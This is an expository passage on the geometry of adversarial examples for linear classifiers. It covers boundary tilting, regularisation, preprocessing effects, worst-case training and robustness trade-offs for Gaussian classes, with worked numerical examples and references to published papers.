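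The average can also mislead when the nearest-centroid classifier makes many errors. Suppose inputs have two coordinates. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with normal noise of standard deviation 2. The second has no noise and equals 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. The nearest-centroid classifier mislabels about 27% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate mislabels none, yet its deviation angle is 63 degrees. Under the worst perturbation of length 0.4, the nearest-centroid classifier has a robust error of 34%, and the other classifier's is still zero. The order reverses for perturbations longer than 0.5, because they can flip every label of the classifier that uses only the second coordinate. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, so it can't be determined from the deviation angle alone.

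Tanay and Griffin take accuracy into account when they classify adversarial examples into three types. Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier. Type 1 affects classifiers whose deviation angle is no larger than that of the most accurate linear classifier, so reducing errors can require the extra vulnerability, as in the two-coordinate example. Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate further, for which some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and less tilted. The hard-margin SVM is affected by type 2, because the nearest-centroid classifier already has the lowest possible error on the half-black images.

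### Angles and units

The deviation angle also depends on the units of the coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, dividing the first coordinate by 100 changes the class means to (0.01, 0.5) and (−0.01, −0.5). The classifier that uses only the second coordinate still labels every input as before, but its deviation angle drops from 63 degrees to about 1. Carmichael and Marron point out that Fisher's linear discriminant is the nearest-centroid rule applied after rescaling the data by their variation within the classes. Its deviation angle is therefore zero in the rescaled coordinates but can be large in the original ones.

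Measuring perturbations in pixel space is reasonable if the attacker alters pixels, and a perturbation's length there is at least somewhat related to how visible it is. But even in pixel space, the deviation angle is a suitable measure only for the l2 norm. A classifier that checks whether just one pixel in the right half is above 0.5 labels all the half-black and half-white images correctly. Its deviation angle is 89.2 degrees, and every image is 0.5 from its boundary in the l2 norm instead of 35.4, so its adversarial examples are very strong by Tanay and Griffin's measure. In the l-infinity norm the distance is also 0.5, but that is the largest possible for any error-free classifier on this task. An attacker limited to small changes per pixel could not fool this classifier, but one who can repaint a single pixel could fool it without anybody noticing.

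## 3s and 7s again: how regularisation and preprocessing change vulnerability

On the half-black and half-white images, the choice between a soft and a hard margin determined whether the boundary tilted. But Tanay and Griffin had added the random images to provoke the tilt. To see whether the same thing happens with real data, they went back to the handwritten 3s and 7s and trained linear SVMs with seven values of the soft-margin parameter C, in powers of ten from 0.00001 to 10. A small C means strong regularisation.

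The deviation angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of C. Under strong regularisation it was 0.048 of a right angle, or about 4 degrees, so the SVM was nearly the nearest-centroid classifier. Under weak regularisation it reached 0.92 of a right angle, or about 83 degrees. The training error fell as C rose and was close to zero from C = 0.1 upwards, but the test error was lowest at C = 0.01 and then rose.

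By the cosine formula, the average distance from the digits to the boundary (counted as negative for mislabelled digits) is proportional to the cosine of this angle. The cosine falls from 0.997 to 0.125 over the sweep, so the boundary ends up about eight times closer to the digits on average, even though the images, the number of pixels and the family of classifiers stay the same.

### Which settings produce which type

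The sweep produces all three of Tanay and Griffin's types of adversarial example. Type 0 affects even the nearest-centroid classifier, type 1 comes with a gain in accuracy, and type 2 comes with no gain.

| C | Appearance of the weights | Errors as C rises | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | average 3 minus average 7 | (starting point) | 0 |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | smooth, broad patterns | training and test error both fall | 1 |
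| 0.1 to 10 | fine-grained, like random noise | training error nears zero, test error rises | 2 |

Tanay and Griffin attribute types 0 and 1 to the limited expressiveness of linear models and type 2 to overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the training images that new images don't share. So the cause of the vulnerability changes with C, even on the same two digits.

The line between the types is approximate for 3s and 7s because nobody knows the most accurate linear classifier for this task. The line is based on the test errors of seven SVMs, and a finer search or a larger training set could move it.

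### The directions in which the boundary tilts

Tanay and Griffin also measured which directions the weight vector turned towards. They removed its component along the nearest-centroid direction and compared the rest with the variation in the training digits, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Tanay and Griffin sorted the resulting 783 directions into 27 groups of 29, from the most variable to the least.

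For C between 0.0001 and 0.01, the weights pointed mostly along high-variance directions. From C = 0.1 upwards, low-variance directions increasingly dominated. At C = 0.01, the setting with the lowest test error, the weights used each group of directions roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the digits within it.

The weights never turned towards the last five groups, which contain the flat directions. A boundary can tilt towards a flat direction without changing any labels, but SVM training never tilts it that way because the 3s and 7s enter the weight vector with opposite signs and equal total weight, which cancels whatever all the images have in common. The dangerous directions are those with a little variance, just enough for training to use them to fit a few awkward digits.

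### Why small weights keep the boundary away

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* explains how a penalty on large weights controls the angle. An SVM minimises the hinge loss, which for an input with label y (+1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The score f(x) equals ‖w‖₂ times the signed distance d(x) to the boundary, so the loss can also be written as

max(0, 1 − ‖w‖₂ · y·d(x)).

The length of w therefore determines which images affect training. Take an image 2 units from the boundary on the correct side. If ‖w‖₂ = 5, its score is 10 and its loss is zero. The loss stays at zero even if the boundary tilts until the image is 0.5 away. If ‖w‖₂ = 0.1, the loss is 0.8, and the same tilt raises it to 0.95.

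With very large weights, only mislabelled images and those extremely close to the boundary have any loss, so training fits those few images regardless of how close the boundary comes to the rest. When the weights are so small that no score reaches 1, every image contributes to the loss, and training can reduce it only by increasing the average of y·d(x). When the classes are equally common, the nearest-centroid direction maximises this average.

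A larger sweep in the same work used 81 strengths of regularisation for each pair of digits and 3,000 training images per digit. The pattern was the same, with the lowest test error at an intermediate strength. The tilt also depended on how hard the digits were to separate, so it was different for 7s and 9s than for 0s and 1s.

Very strong regularisation can misplace the boundary even when the classes are the same size, because the average of y·d(x) then doesn't depend on the constant term b. At the strongest setting, the SVM for 1s and 8s had very high training and test errors.

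### Normalised and whitened pixels

Choosing C for the lowest test error doesn't guarantee a small angle if the pixels have had standard preprocessing. Tanay and Griffin tried two common methods on the 3s and 7s. Pixelwise normalisation subtracts each pixel's average across the training images, then divides by its standard deviation across them. PCA whitening does the same to the principal components. For each method they chose the C that performed best.

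| Preprocessing | Test error | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | Where the largest weights lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 | a few pixels at the edge of the image |
| PCA whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 | a few pixels in the top right corner |

Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than the best SVM on raw pixels, and both were more tilted than any of the seven. Both preprocessing methods are linear, so each classifier is still a weighted sum of the original pixels, and the angles are measured using those pixel weights.

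After normalisation, an attacker can change the label by altering only the pixels around the digit. After whitening, the distance between a typical 3 and its mirror image across the boundary was of the order of 10⁻¹⁸, far below the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, which is about 0.004. The whitened classifier is also highly sensitive to random noise, yet it works well on ordinary test digits, presumably because the same corner is blank in the test and training images.

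The cause is the division by the standard deviation. If pixel i has standard deviation σᵢ and the SVM gives the normalised pixel a weight vᵢ, the weight on the original pixel is wᵢ = vᵢ/σᵢ. Suppose a pixel in the middle of the digit has σ = 0.3 and a pixel near the edge has σ = 0.003, and the SVM gives them weights of 1 and 0.1 after normalisation. The weights on the original pixels are then 3.3 and 33. The edge pixel adds less to the SVM's penalty than the central pixel does, but an attacker can change the score by 1 by moving the edge pixel by only 0.03, compared with 0.3 for the central pixel.

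In terms of the original pixels, the SVM now penalises the sum of (σᵢwᵢ)² instead of the sum of wᵢ². A large weight adds almost nothing to this penalty if the pixel hardly varies. The penalty still protects the classifier against an attacker who finds a change of one standard deviation equally hard in every pixel, but a real attacker isn't restricted in this way.

Whitening took this to an extreme because of rounding errors. Some components should have had no variance, but limited numerical precision left them a tiny amount, which whitening scaled up to match the variance of the other components. If the leftover standard deviation were 10⁻¹⁸, a whitened weight of 1 would become a weight of 10¹⁸ in the original coordinates. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling, as some programs do, would avoid this.

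The paper presents both results as type 2, but the test errors don't establish that. An SVM that is more accurate than all the less tilted ones looks like type 1. Showing that its vulnerability is avoidable would require finding a less tilted classifier with the same error, perhaps by setting the weights of the edge pixels to zero. That would probably work, since the digit doesn't extend to those pixels.

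### Sparse components

A different kind of preprocessing might reduce vulnerability. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels. In both cases, the classifier receives the 100 to 200 leading components, which are not divided by their standard deviations.

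Their theory covers a linear classifier on top of the components. If the rows of a matrix W hold the components and u holds the classifier's weights, the weights on the pixels are Wᵀu. An input's l-infinity distance to the boundary is its score divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. Lowering this norm without lowering the scores makes the classifier more robust, and the researchers argue that sparse components do this.

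A single component of Euclidean length 1 that uses all 784 pixels can have an l1 norm of up to √784 = 28. One that uses 5% of them, about 39 pixels, can't exceed √39 ≈ 6.2. But a classifier that combines 100 such components may still put weight on every pixel, so its l1 norm isn't guaranteed to be smaller.

The argument is much weaker for the l2 norm. The components of ordinary PCA are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so ‖Wᵀu‖₂ equals ‖u‖₂. The sparse components also have length 1 in the researchers' formulation, so their l2 bound can't be lower than it is for ordinary PCA.

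The experiments mostly fit this calculation, although Steunou and colleagues ran them with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear classifier. On MNIST, when an attacker changed each pixel by 0.1 in a single step, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. Under l2 perturbations, the two performed about equally when the perturbations were small and differed only when they were larger. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, sparse PCA had a clear advantage under l2 attacks, which the linear theory doesn't explain.

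### Training on the worst perturbation

An alternative to a weight penalty is to train the classifier on perturbed inputs. For deep networks, this means searching for a bad perturbation of every image at every training step, but for a linear classifier one can compute the worst perturbation exactly.

Let ℓ be a loss that falls as the margin y·f(x) rises, such as the hinge loss or the loss of logistic regression. By the argument behind the distance formula, an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁ and no more, whatever the input. The worst loss is therefore

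ℓ(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁).

For l2 perturbations of length at most ε, the same argument gives ℓ(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₂). In both cases, training on the worst perturbations means subtracting ε times the dual norm of w from every margin and training as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the l-infinity version for logistic regression in 2014 and noted that it resembles an l1 penalty on the weights.

An ordinary penalty is a separate term, so it favours smaller weights no matter how well the classifier does. Worst-case training puts the norm inside the loss, where it can stop having an effect. In the earlier example, w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (3, 2). If the true label is +1, the margin is 7, and an attack of ε = 0.5 per coordinate lowers it to 3.5. The hinge loss is zero before and after the attack, so this input does not push the weights to shrink. The same attack would lower a margin of 2 to −1.5,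 giving a loss of 2.5.

When the weights are so small that no margin exceeds 1, subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin raises every hinge loss by ε‖w‖₁, so worst-case training is the same as adding a penalty of ε‖w‖₁.

In 2009, five years before the linear explanation, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a related result in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They considered an attacker who can perturb any of the training images, as long as the sizes of the perturbations add up to at most c. Each unit of perturbation can raise the total hinge loss by at most the dual norm of w. If the classes can't be separated, the classifier mislabels at least one image, and the attacker can achieve this maximum by applying the whole perturbation to that image. The worst-case total hinge loss is therefore the ordinary total plus c times the dual norm of w.

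That is the objective of a regularised SVM. SVMs usually penalise the square of the norm, which gives the same family of classifiers with a different constant. So using an ordinary weight penalty amounts to training against an attacker who has to share a budget between images. The best defence against that attacker need not be the best against one who can move every image by ε.

Worst-case training can't rescue a task on which the class means are close together. If the classes are equally common, the average margin after the l2 attack is at most

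‖w‖₂ (½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ − ε),

where m₁ and m₋₁ are the class means. Once ε exceeds half the distance between them, this is negative for every nonzero w. Because the loss is convex, no classifier can then do better than one whose weights are all zero, and training returns a constant. The same holds under the l-infinity norm, with the distance between the means measured in that norm. On the lines task with 2,500 pixels, this happens as soon as ε exceeds 0.002 per pixel.

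### Whether deep networks overfit by tilting

The weakly regularised SVMs on 3s and 7s further supported Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that the decision boundaries of deep networks tilt too. If the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, they come from overfitting, and better regularisation might remove them.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* describes a small test of weight decay, the usual form of L2 regularisation for networks, on LeNet, an early convolutional network trained on all ten MNIST digits. Training with 1,000 times as much weight decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. Fooling the network also took larger perturbations, and these made more sense to a person.

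This agrees with the hypothesis, but the same researchers found that weight decay seemed to help less in more nonlinear models. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that an l1 penalty failed on another kind of network for MNIST, where a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5% and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. The preprocessing results suggest one reason penalties might fail. Only the first layer of a network works directly on pixels, so small weights in later layers needn't mean large distances in pixel space.

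*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presented a more serious challenge. If adversarial perturbations only exploited quirks that a network had picked up from its training images, they would contain no information about unseen images. To test this on CIFAR-10, the researchers chose a random class for each training photograph, perturbed the photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "ship".

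They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a normally trained network. In a harsher version, every photograph of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would answer wrongly. The network trained on these photographs still got about 44% right.

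The faint perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify new photographs. This is strong evidence that overfitting alone doesn't cause deep networks' adversarial examples. It doesn't prove that every adversarial perturbation contains such patterns, since the new network could have learned from only some of them.

The experiment does not rule out tilting itself. A direction in which the data vary little may still separate the classes, and a classifier that tilts towards it becomes more accurate and easier to fool. Its adversarial examples would then be type 1 instead of type 2. Ilyas and colleagues' analysis of two Gaussian classes leads to a similar conclusion, because the vulnerability there comes from a mismatch between how the data vary and the norm that limits the attacker.

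### Whether adversarial training removes the tilt

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that training on adversarial examples removes the boundary's tilt towards low-variance directions. This would explain their finding that adversarial examples for networks trained this way looked more like natural images, because without the tilt an attacker would have to move an image towards real images of the other class.

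They tested the conjecture only on two clouds of points in two dimensions. A small network trained normally had a tilted boundary. Training on adversarial examples straightened it, and stronger attacks during training straightened it more.

For linear classifiers, the derivation above shows when this should happen. Every clean half-black image is 0.35 from the boundary of the classifier with the chequerboard pattern. If training uses l2 perturbations of length 1, that classifier fails on every image, while the untilted one fails on none.

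When 5% of the images are random, the effect of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack. By the rough calculation for the hard-margin SVM, every training image is at least about 1.3 from its boundary, so perturbations of length 1 would not change how any of them is classified. Training against such a weak attack can therefore leave most of the tilt in place. It would even favour the tilted boundary over the nearest-centroid classifier's, which mislabels some of the random images. Perturbations of length 2 would fool the hard-margin SVM on nearly every ordinary image, so training against them would have to reduce the tilt and misclassify some random images.

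### The linear and tilting explanations in 2026

Researchers still haven't settled on either explanation for deep networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that the linear explanation doesn't explain why attacks that take many small steps succeed. On a linear classifier, one step along the signs of the weights is the best l-infinity attack, so extra steps can't help, but they help a good deal on deep networks, which suggests that curvature matters. Salvatore and colleagues describe tilting as a geometric alternative, and they regard the account of Ilyas and colleagues as a retreat from the goal of making machine vision work like human vision.

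Their own explanation concerns the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the natural photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. They argue that such a large set comes close to every image. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

This can't be the explanation for linear classifiers. The inputs that a linear classifier confidently assigns to a class fill a half-space, which has as many dimensions as the input space whatever the weights are. That is true of both the robust classifier for half-black images and its chequerboard counterpart.

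In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) give much the same summary of the linear case as Tanay and Griffin, in which vulnerability arises when an input lies close to the boundary. They add that experiments have found deep networks to be linear only locally.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the decision boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. In a normally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the 50th direction. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets.

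But a linear classifier with ten classes could not produce this result, because the differences between its ten weight vectors span at most nine dimensions. After nine orthogonal directions, no further orthogonal direction would change the label.

Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the images and flattened them. The more robust networks were therefore closer to linear near the data. One would expect the opposite if linear behaviour caused the vulnerability. The researchers did not test whether overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks, and they leave the relationship between adversarial directions, curvature and overfitting for future work.

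## Two Gaussian classes: when the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust

On handwritten 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin could only estimate how much of the vulnerability was avoidable. For normally distributed data, we can calculate it exactly, because one short formula gives the risk and the robust error of every linear classifier.

Suppose two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are equally common. Inputs from each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose also that the classifier's designer knows μ and Σ exactly, so the number of training examples doesn't matter.

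### Risk and robust error

For an input x with label y, the margin y·f(x) is positive when the classifier is right. It is a weighted sum of normal variables plus a constant, so it is normal too. With b = 0, its mean is w·μ and its variance is wᵀΣw in both classes. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, then

risk = Φ( −w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ).

As in worst-case training, an attack of size ε lowers every margin by ε times the dual norm of w, so

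robust error = Φ( (ε‖w‖_dual − w·μ) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives this formula for a wide range of norms. When w·μ is larger than ε‖w‖_dual, b = 0 is the best choice, because a nonzero b raises the robust error on one class by more than it lowers it on the other. When w·μ is smaller, the robust error at b = 0 exceeds 50%, and a classifier that gives every input the same label does better.

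Under the l2 norm, an input's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side, is normal with mean w·μ/‖w‖₂ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw)/‖w‖₂. The risk is the probability that this distance is below zero, and the robust error is the probability that it is below ε. A classifier can therefore have a tiny risk even if its inputs lie very close to the boundary, provided that the standard deviation of their distances is much smaller than the mean.

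### Equal variance in every direction

If every direction has the same variance σ², the l2 robust error becomes

Φ( (ε − ‖μ‖₂ cos δ) / σ ),

where δ is the deviation angle. An angle of zero minimises this for every ε, including ε = 0. The nearest-centroid classifier is therefore the most accurate linear classifier and also the most robust one, whatever the length of the perturbation.

The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates. In the earlier example, the signal per pixel shrank from 0.05 to 0.005 as the image grew from 100 to 10,000 pixels. Both sizes have ‖μ‖₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, so a perturbation of length 0.25 raises the error from 2.3% to 15.9% for both. The classifier is easier to fool on the larger images only if the limit applies to the change per pixel.

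Under the l-infinity norm, the most accurate and most robust linear classifiers can differ even when the variances are equal. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that the weights of the most robust linear classifier are then the entries of μ moved towards zero by ε, with entries smaller than ε in absolute value set to zero. For μ = (1, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, the weights are (0.9, 0). An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.1 can erase the difference between the classes in the second coordinate, so a weight there would only help the attacker. The difference between the two classifiers matters most when a task has many weak features.

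### One wide coordinate and one narrow one

When the variances differ, the most accurate linear classifier has w = Σ⁻¹μ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which divides each coordinate's mean by its variance if the coordinates vary independently.

Let μ = (1, 0.05), and let the standard deviations be 1 for the first coordinate, x₁, and 0.01 for the second, x₂. The class means are far apart in x₁, but the classes overlap there. In x₂ they are only 0.1 apart, which is ten standard deviations, so x₂ almost determines the class.

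| | Most accurate classifier | Nearest-centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 500) | (1, 0.05) |
| Mean signed distance from the boundary | 0.052 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of that distance | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| Risk | 1.7 in 10 million | 15.8% |
| Robust error, l2 perturbation of 0.1 | all but about 1 in a million | 18.3% |

The most accurate classifier has a deviation angle of 87 degrees, about the same as the hard-margin SVM on the half-black images with 5% noise. The SVM's tilt came from fitting random images and did not improve accuracy on new data. Here the tilt cuts the risk from 15.8% to almost zero, because x₂ carries information about the class.

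The gain in accuracy can also be too small for any user to notice. If the mean of x₁ is 5 instead of 1, the nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies about 3 inputs in 10 million, and about 5 in 10 million under a perturbation of length 0.1. The most accurate classifier misclassifies less than one input in a trillion, but half of all inputs under a perturbation of the same length. This is still type 1 in Tanay and Griffin's scheme.

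*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) gives a similar construction in many dimensions. The difference between the class means is large within a low-dimensional subspace and spread thinly over the remaining dimensions. A classifier that first projects the data onto the subspace has a low robust error, while the most accurate classifier has a robust error close to one half.

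### The most robust direction

Finding the most robust linear classifier under the l2 norm means maximising

(w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw).

Setting the derivative to zero gives μ = ε·w/‖w‖₂ + k·Σw, where k is a positive number that depends on the length of w. Since the length doesn't affect any label, one can choose it so that k = 1. Writing λ for ε/‖w‖₂ then gives (Σ + λI)w = μ, or

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ,

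where I is the identity matrix. The solution is the global best, because maximising w·μ − ε‖w‖₂ while keeping wᵀΣw at or below 1 is a concave problem.

The value of λ satisfies λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε. The left side increases from 0 towards ‖μ‖₂ as λ grows, so each ε below ‖μ‖₂ determines exactly one λ. At λ = 0 the formula gives the most accurate classifier. As λ grows, Σ becomes negligible relative to λI, and the direction approaches that of μ, which the nearest-centroid classifier uses.

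For μ = (1, 0.05), the formulas give these values:

| Perturbation length ε | λ | Deviation angle of the most robust classifier | Its robust error | Robust error of the most accurate classifier | Robust error of the nearest-centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87.0° | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | 15.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 87.0° | 0.002% | 0.002% | 16.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.0004 | 86.6° | 7.9% | 12.0% | 16.8% |
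| 0.05 | 0.0079 | 78° | 16.0% | 42% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 27° | 18.1% | nearly 100% | 18.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.9° | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |

The most robust direction changes little until ε nears 0.05, the distance in x₂ from the midpoint to either class mean. Above 0.05, an attacker can erase the information in x₂, so the best classifier has to rely on x₁, which alone gives a risk of about 16%.

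Fitting the labels by least squares with the penalty λ‖w‖₂² gives a weight vector in the same direction as the formula, so L2 regularisation of the right strength produces the most robust linear classifier. Adding independent noise of variance λ to every coordinate has the same effect, because it changes the covariance to Σ + λI. Dobriban and colleagues note a similar link between robustness and noise for classes of unequal size, and warn that one has to tune the amount of noise very carefully.

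### Nonlinear classifiers on the same data

On the lines task, replacing the linear classifier with a quadratic one removed the vulnerability. But Bhagoji and colleagues prove that for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, no classifier has lower robust error than the best linear one. This holds for any convex, symmetric set of allowed perturbations, including those defined by l2 and l-infinity limits.

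Their proof uses the fact that an attacker can sometimes move two inputs of opposite classes to the same point, where any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. For the l2 norm, the argument takes a few lines. Suppose the attacker shifts every input of class +1 by −z and every input of class −1 by z, where z = λw has length ε. The shifted classes are still Gaussian, with means μ − z and −(μ − z). By the formula for the most robust direction, μ − z = Σw, so even the best classifier for the shifted data has an error of

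Φ( −√(wᵀΣw) ).

This is a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier, linear or not. The linear classifier with weights w attains it, since substituting w·μ = wᵀΣw + ε‖w‖₂ into the formula for the robust error gives the same value.

In the example with ε = 0.1, the shift z is about (0.087, 0.050). It moves the class means to about (0.913, 0.00005) and (−0.913, −0.00005), which nearly eliminates their difference in x₂. Every classifier, linear or not, therefore has a robust error of at least 18.1%.

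Very accurate classifiers do far worse than this floor. An attacker can shift x₂ by 0.1, which gives inputs of class +1 the same distribution of x₂ as class −1. The shifted inputs then differ from class −1 only in x₁, which averages 1 instead of −1, a gap of two standard deviations. Any classifier that errs only 1.7 times in 10 million must label nearly all unshifted inputs of class −1 correctly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible test between two known distributions, such a classifier can label at most about 0.15% of the shifted inputs correctly, so the attack fools it on more than 99.8% of inputs. Even a classifier that errs once in a thousand is fooled on at least 81%.

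This confirms the task reading of the linear explanation, because every sufficiently accurate linear classifier on this data is vulnerable. But linearity can't be the cause, since every sufficiently accurate nonlinear classifier is vulnerable too. When the mean of x₁ is 5, the nearest-centroid classifier is linear, accurate and robust, so linearity isn't the cause there either, and the vulnerability comes from pursuing the last small gain in accuracy.

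As on the lines task, whether these label changes are errors depends on the true rule. If the true rule has weights (1, 500), an input whose x₂ has moved from 0.05 to −0.05 usually belongs to the other class, and by the strict definition the most accurate classifier has no adversarial examples.

The theorem also requires the two classes to have the same covariance. If the covariances differ, the most accurate classifier generally has a curved boundary and may not be robust. Dobriban and colleagues describe a result by Richardson and Weiss in which one class has almost no variance in some direction, so nearly all inputs of that class lie close to the boundary of the most accurate classifier.

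### When one class is more common

Dobriban and colleagues extend the result to classes of unequal size, for equal variances and l2 perturbations. They show that for any classifier, some linear classifier with weights μ and a suitable constant term has both risk and robust error at least as low.

The proof uses a fact about normal distributions. Among sets of inputs with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane) gains the least probability when every point within ε of the set is added to it. The robust error is the probability that an input is within ε of a mislabelled one, so for a given ordinary error, a flat boundary keeps the robust error as small as possible.

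The most accurate classifier and the most robust one then have the same weights but different constant terms. In one of their examples, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, every standard deviation is 1, class +1 makes up 20% of the inputs, and the attacker can move an input by 0.5. Each classifier predicts class +1 when the input's coordinate along μ exceeds a threshold, and their formulas give these errors:

| Classifier | Threshold | Risk | Robust error |
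|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Most robust | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predicts −1 | none | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the most accurate classifier does worse than always predicting the common class. The most robust classifier does better under attack, but it mislabels about 65% of the rare class even without one. This result covers all classifiers, so no network could avoid the trade-off, however much data it had. With classes of equal size, both thresholds are zero and the trade-off disappears.

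For unequal variances, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the most robust of all classifiers is linear if μ lies entirely in the directions of smallest variance. Their proof doesn't cover μ = (1, 0.05), which points mostly along the higher-variance coordinate. Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem covers that example, but only when the classes are equally common.

### The data's geometry and the attacker's norm

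Most of the trouble with x₂ arises because the l2 norm used to measure perturbations ignores how much the data vary in each direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) attributes adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch. The Mahalanobis distance, which is defined by the covariance, measures a change in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. In the example, moving x₁ by 0.1 has a length of 0.1 by either measure, but moving x₂ by 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 0.1 and a Mahalanobis length of 10. An l2 attacker can therefore have a large effect on the classifier with a small l2 perturbation.

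Ilyas and colleagues study a learner that estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. They calculate how much an attacker can raise this learner's loss when longer perturbations carry a larger penalty. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. With two coordinates and a penalty constant of 10, their formula gives an increase nearly seven times as large for variances of 1.8 and 0.2 as for variances of 1 and 1.

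They also work out what the learner estimates when it trains against l2 perturbations. For small enough perturbations, it still finds the true mean, but its covariance becomes

½Σ + tI + √(tΣ + ¼Σ²),

where t is zero without an attacker and becomes larger for stronger attacks. Like Σ + λI, this makes the narrow directions look wider than they are, so the classifier gives them less weight. The two expressions differ because Ilyas and colleagues minimise a likelihood loss and not the error rate.

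Bhagoji and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They also showed that without the mismatch, when the attacker's perturbation is limited by its Mahalanobis length, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one for every perturbation size. If only the attacker's norm is changed in the example, a perturbation of Mahalanobis length 0.1 raises the classifier's error from 1.7 to just 2.9 in 10 million.

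Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability "does not stem from using a specific model class". The Gaussian results support this for data of this kind, but it does not hold for all data. The lines task has a robust quadratic classifier but no linear classifier that is both accurate and robust. Their claim that the norm is a human choice is better supported, because nothing in the Gaussian data favours Euclidean length over Mahalanobis length.

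### How closely Gaussian classes resemble real data

Dobriban and colleagues defend the Gaussian model by noting that a normal distribution approximates many datasets well. Hayes (2020) is more cautious in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*. He trained a linear classifier on one-dimensional data with class means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the attacker move each training input by up to 20. The attacker could push almost every input far into the other class, but the classifier still correctly labeled 84.06% of unaltered inputs, close to the best possible 84.13%.

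The loss was lowest at a weight of zero. But Hayes used gradient descent with a fixed step size, which moves the weight back and forth across zero, and the weight spends more steps above zero than below. In one dimension, any positive weight gives the most accurate classifier. Hayes found no such effect when he trained a nonlinear classifier on CIFAR-10. His result concerns training, so it doesn't affect the proofs about the best possible classifier, but it shows that results from a simple Gaussian task may not hold for photographs.

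Handwritten digits give a more direct test. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images each of 3s and 7s and calculated the lowest robust error any classifier could have on them, by matching 3s with 7s that an attacker could turn into the same image. For l-infinity perturbations, this lowest error was almost always zero until the change per pixel reached 0.5, when an attacker can turn any two images into the same uniform grey. The logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues had 99% error at a change of 0.25.

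On these images, the limit for all classifiers leaves plenty of room for improvement at 0.25 per pixel. The calculation covers only the sampled images, so it doesn't show that a robust rule would also work on new digits, or that the rule would have to be nonlinear. But it doesn't support the idea that digits are like the Gaussian example, where overlap between the classes makes a high robust error unavoidable.

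## One strong feature and many weak ones: when every accurate classifier is vulnerable

In the Gaussian example, one narrow coordinate made a classifier accurate but easy to fool. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows the same effect with thousands of coordinates that each carry almost no information about the class.

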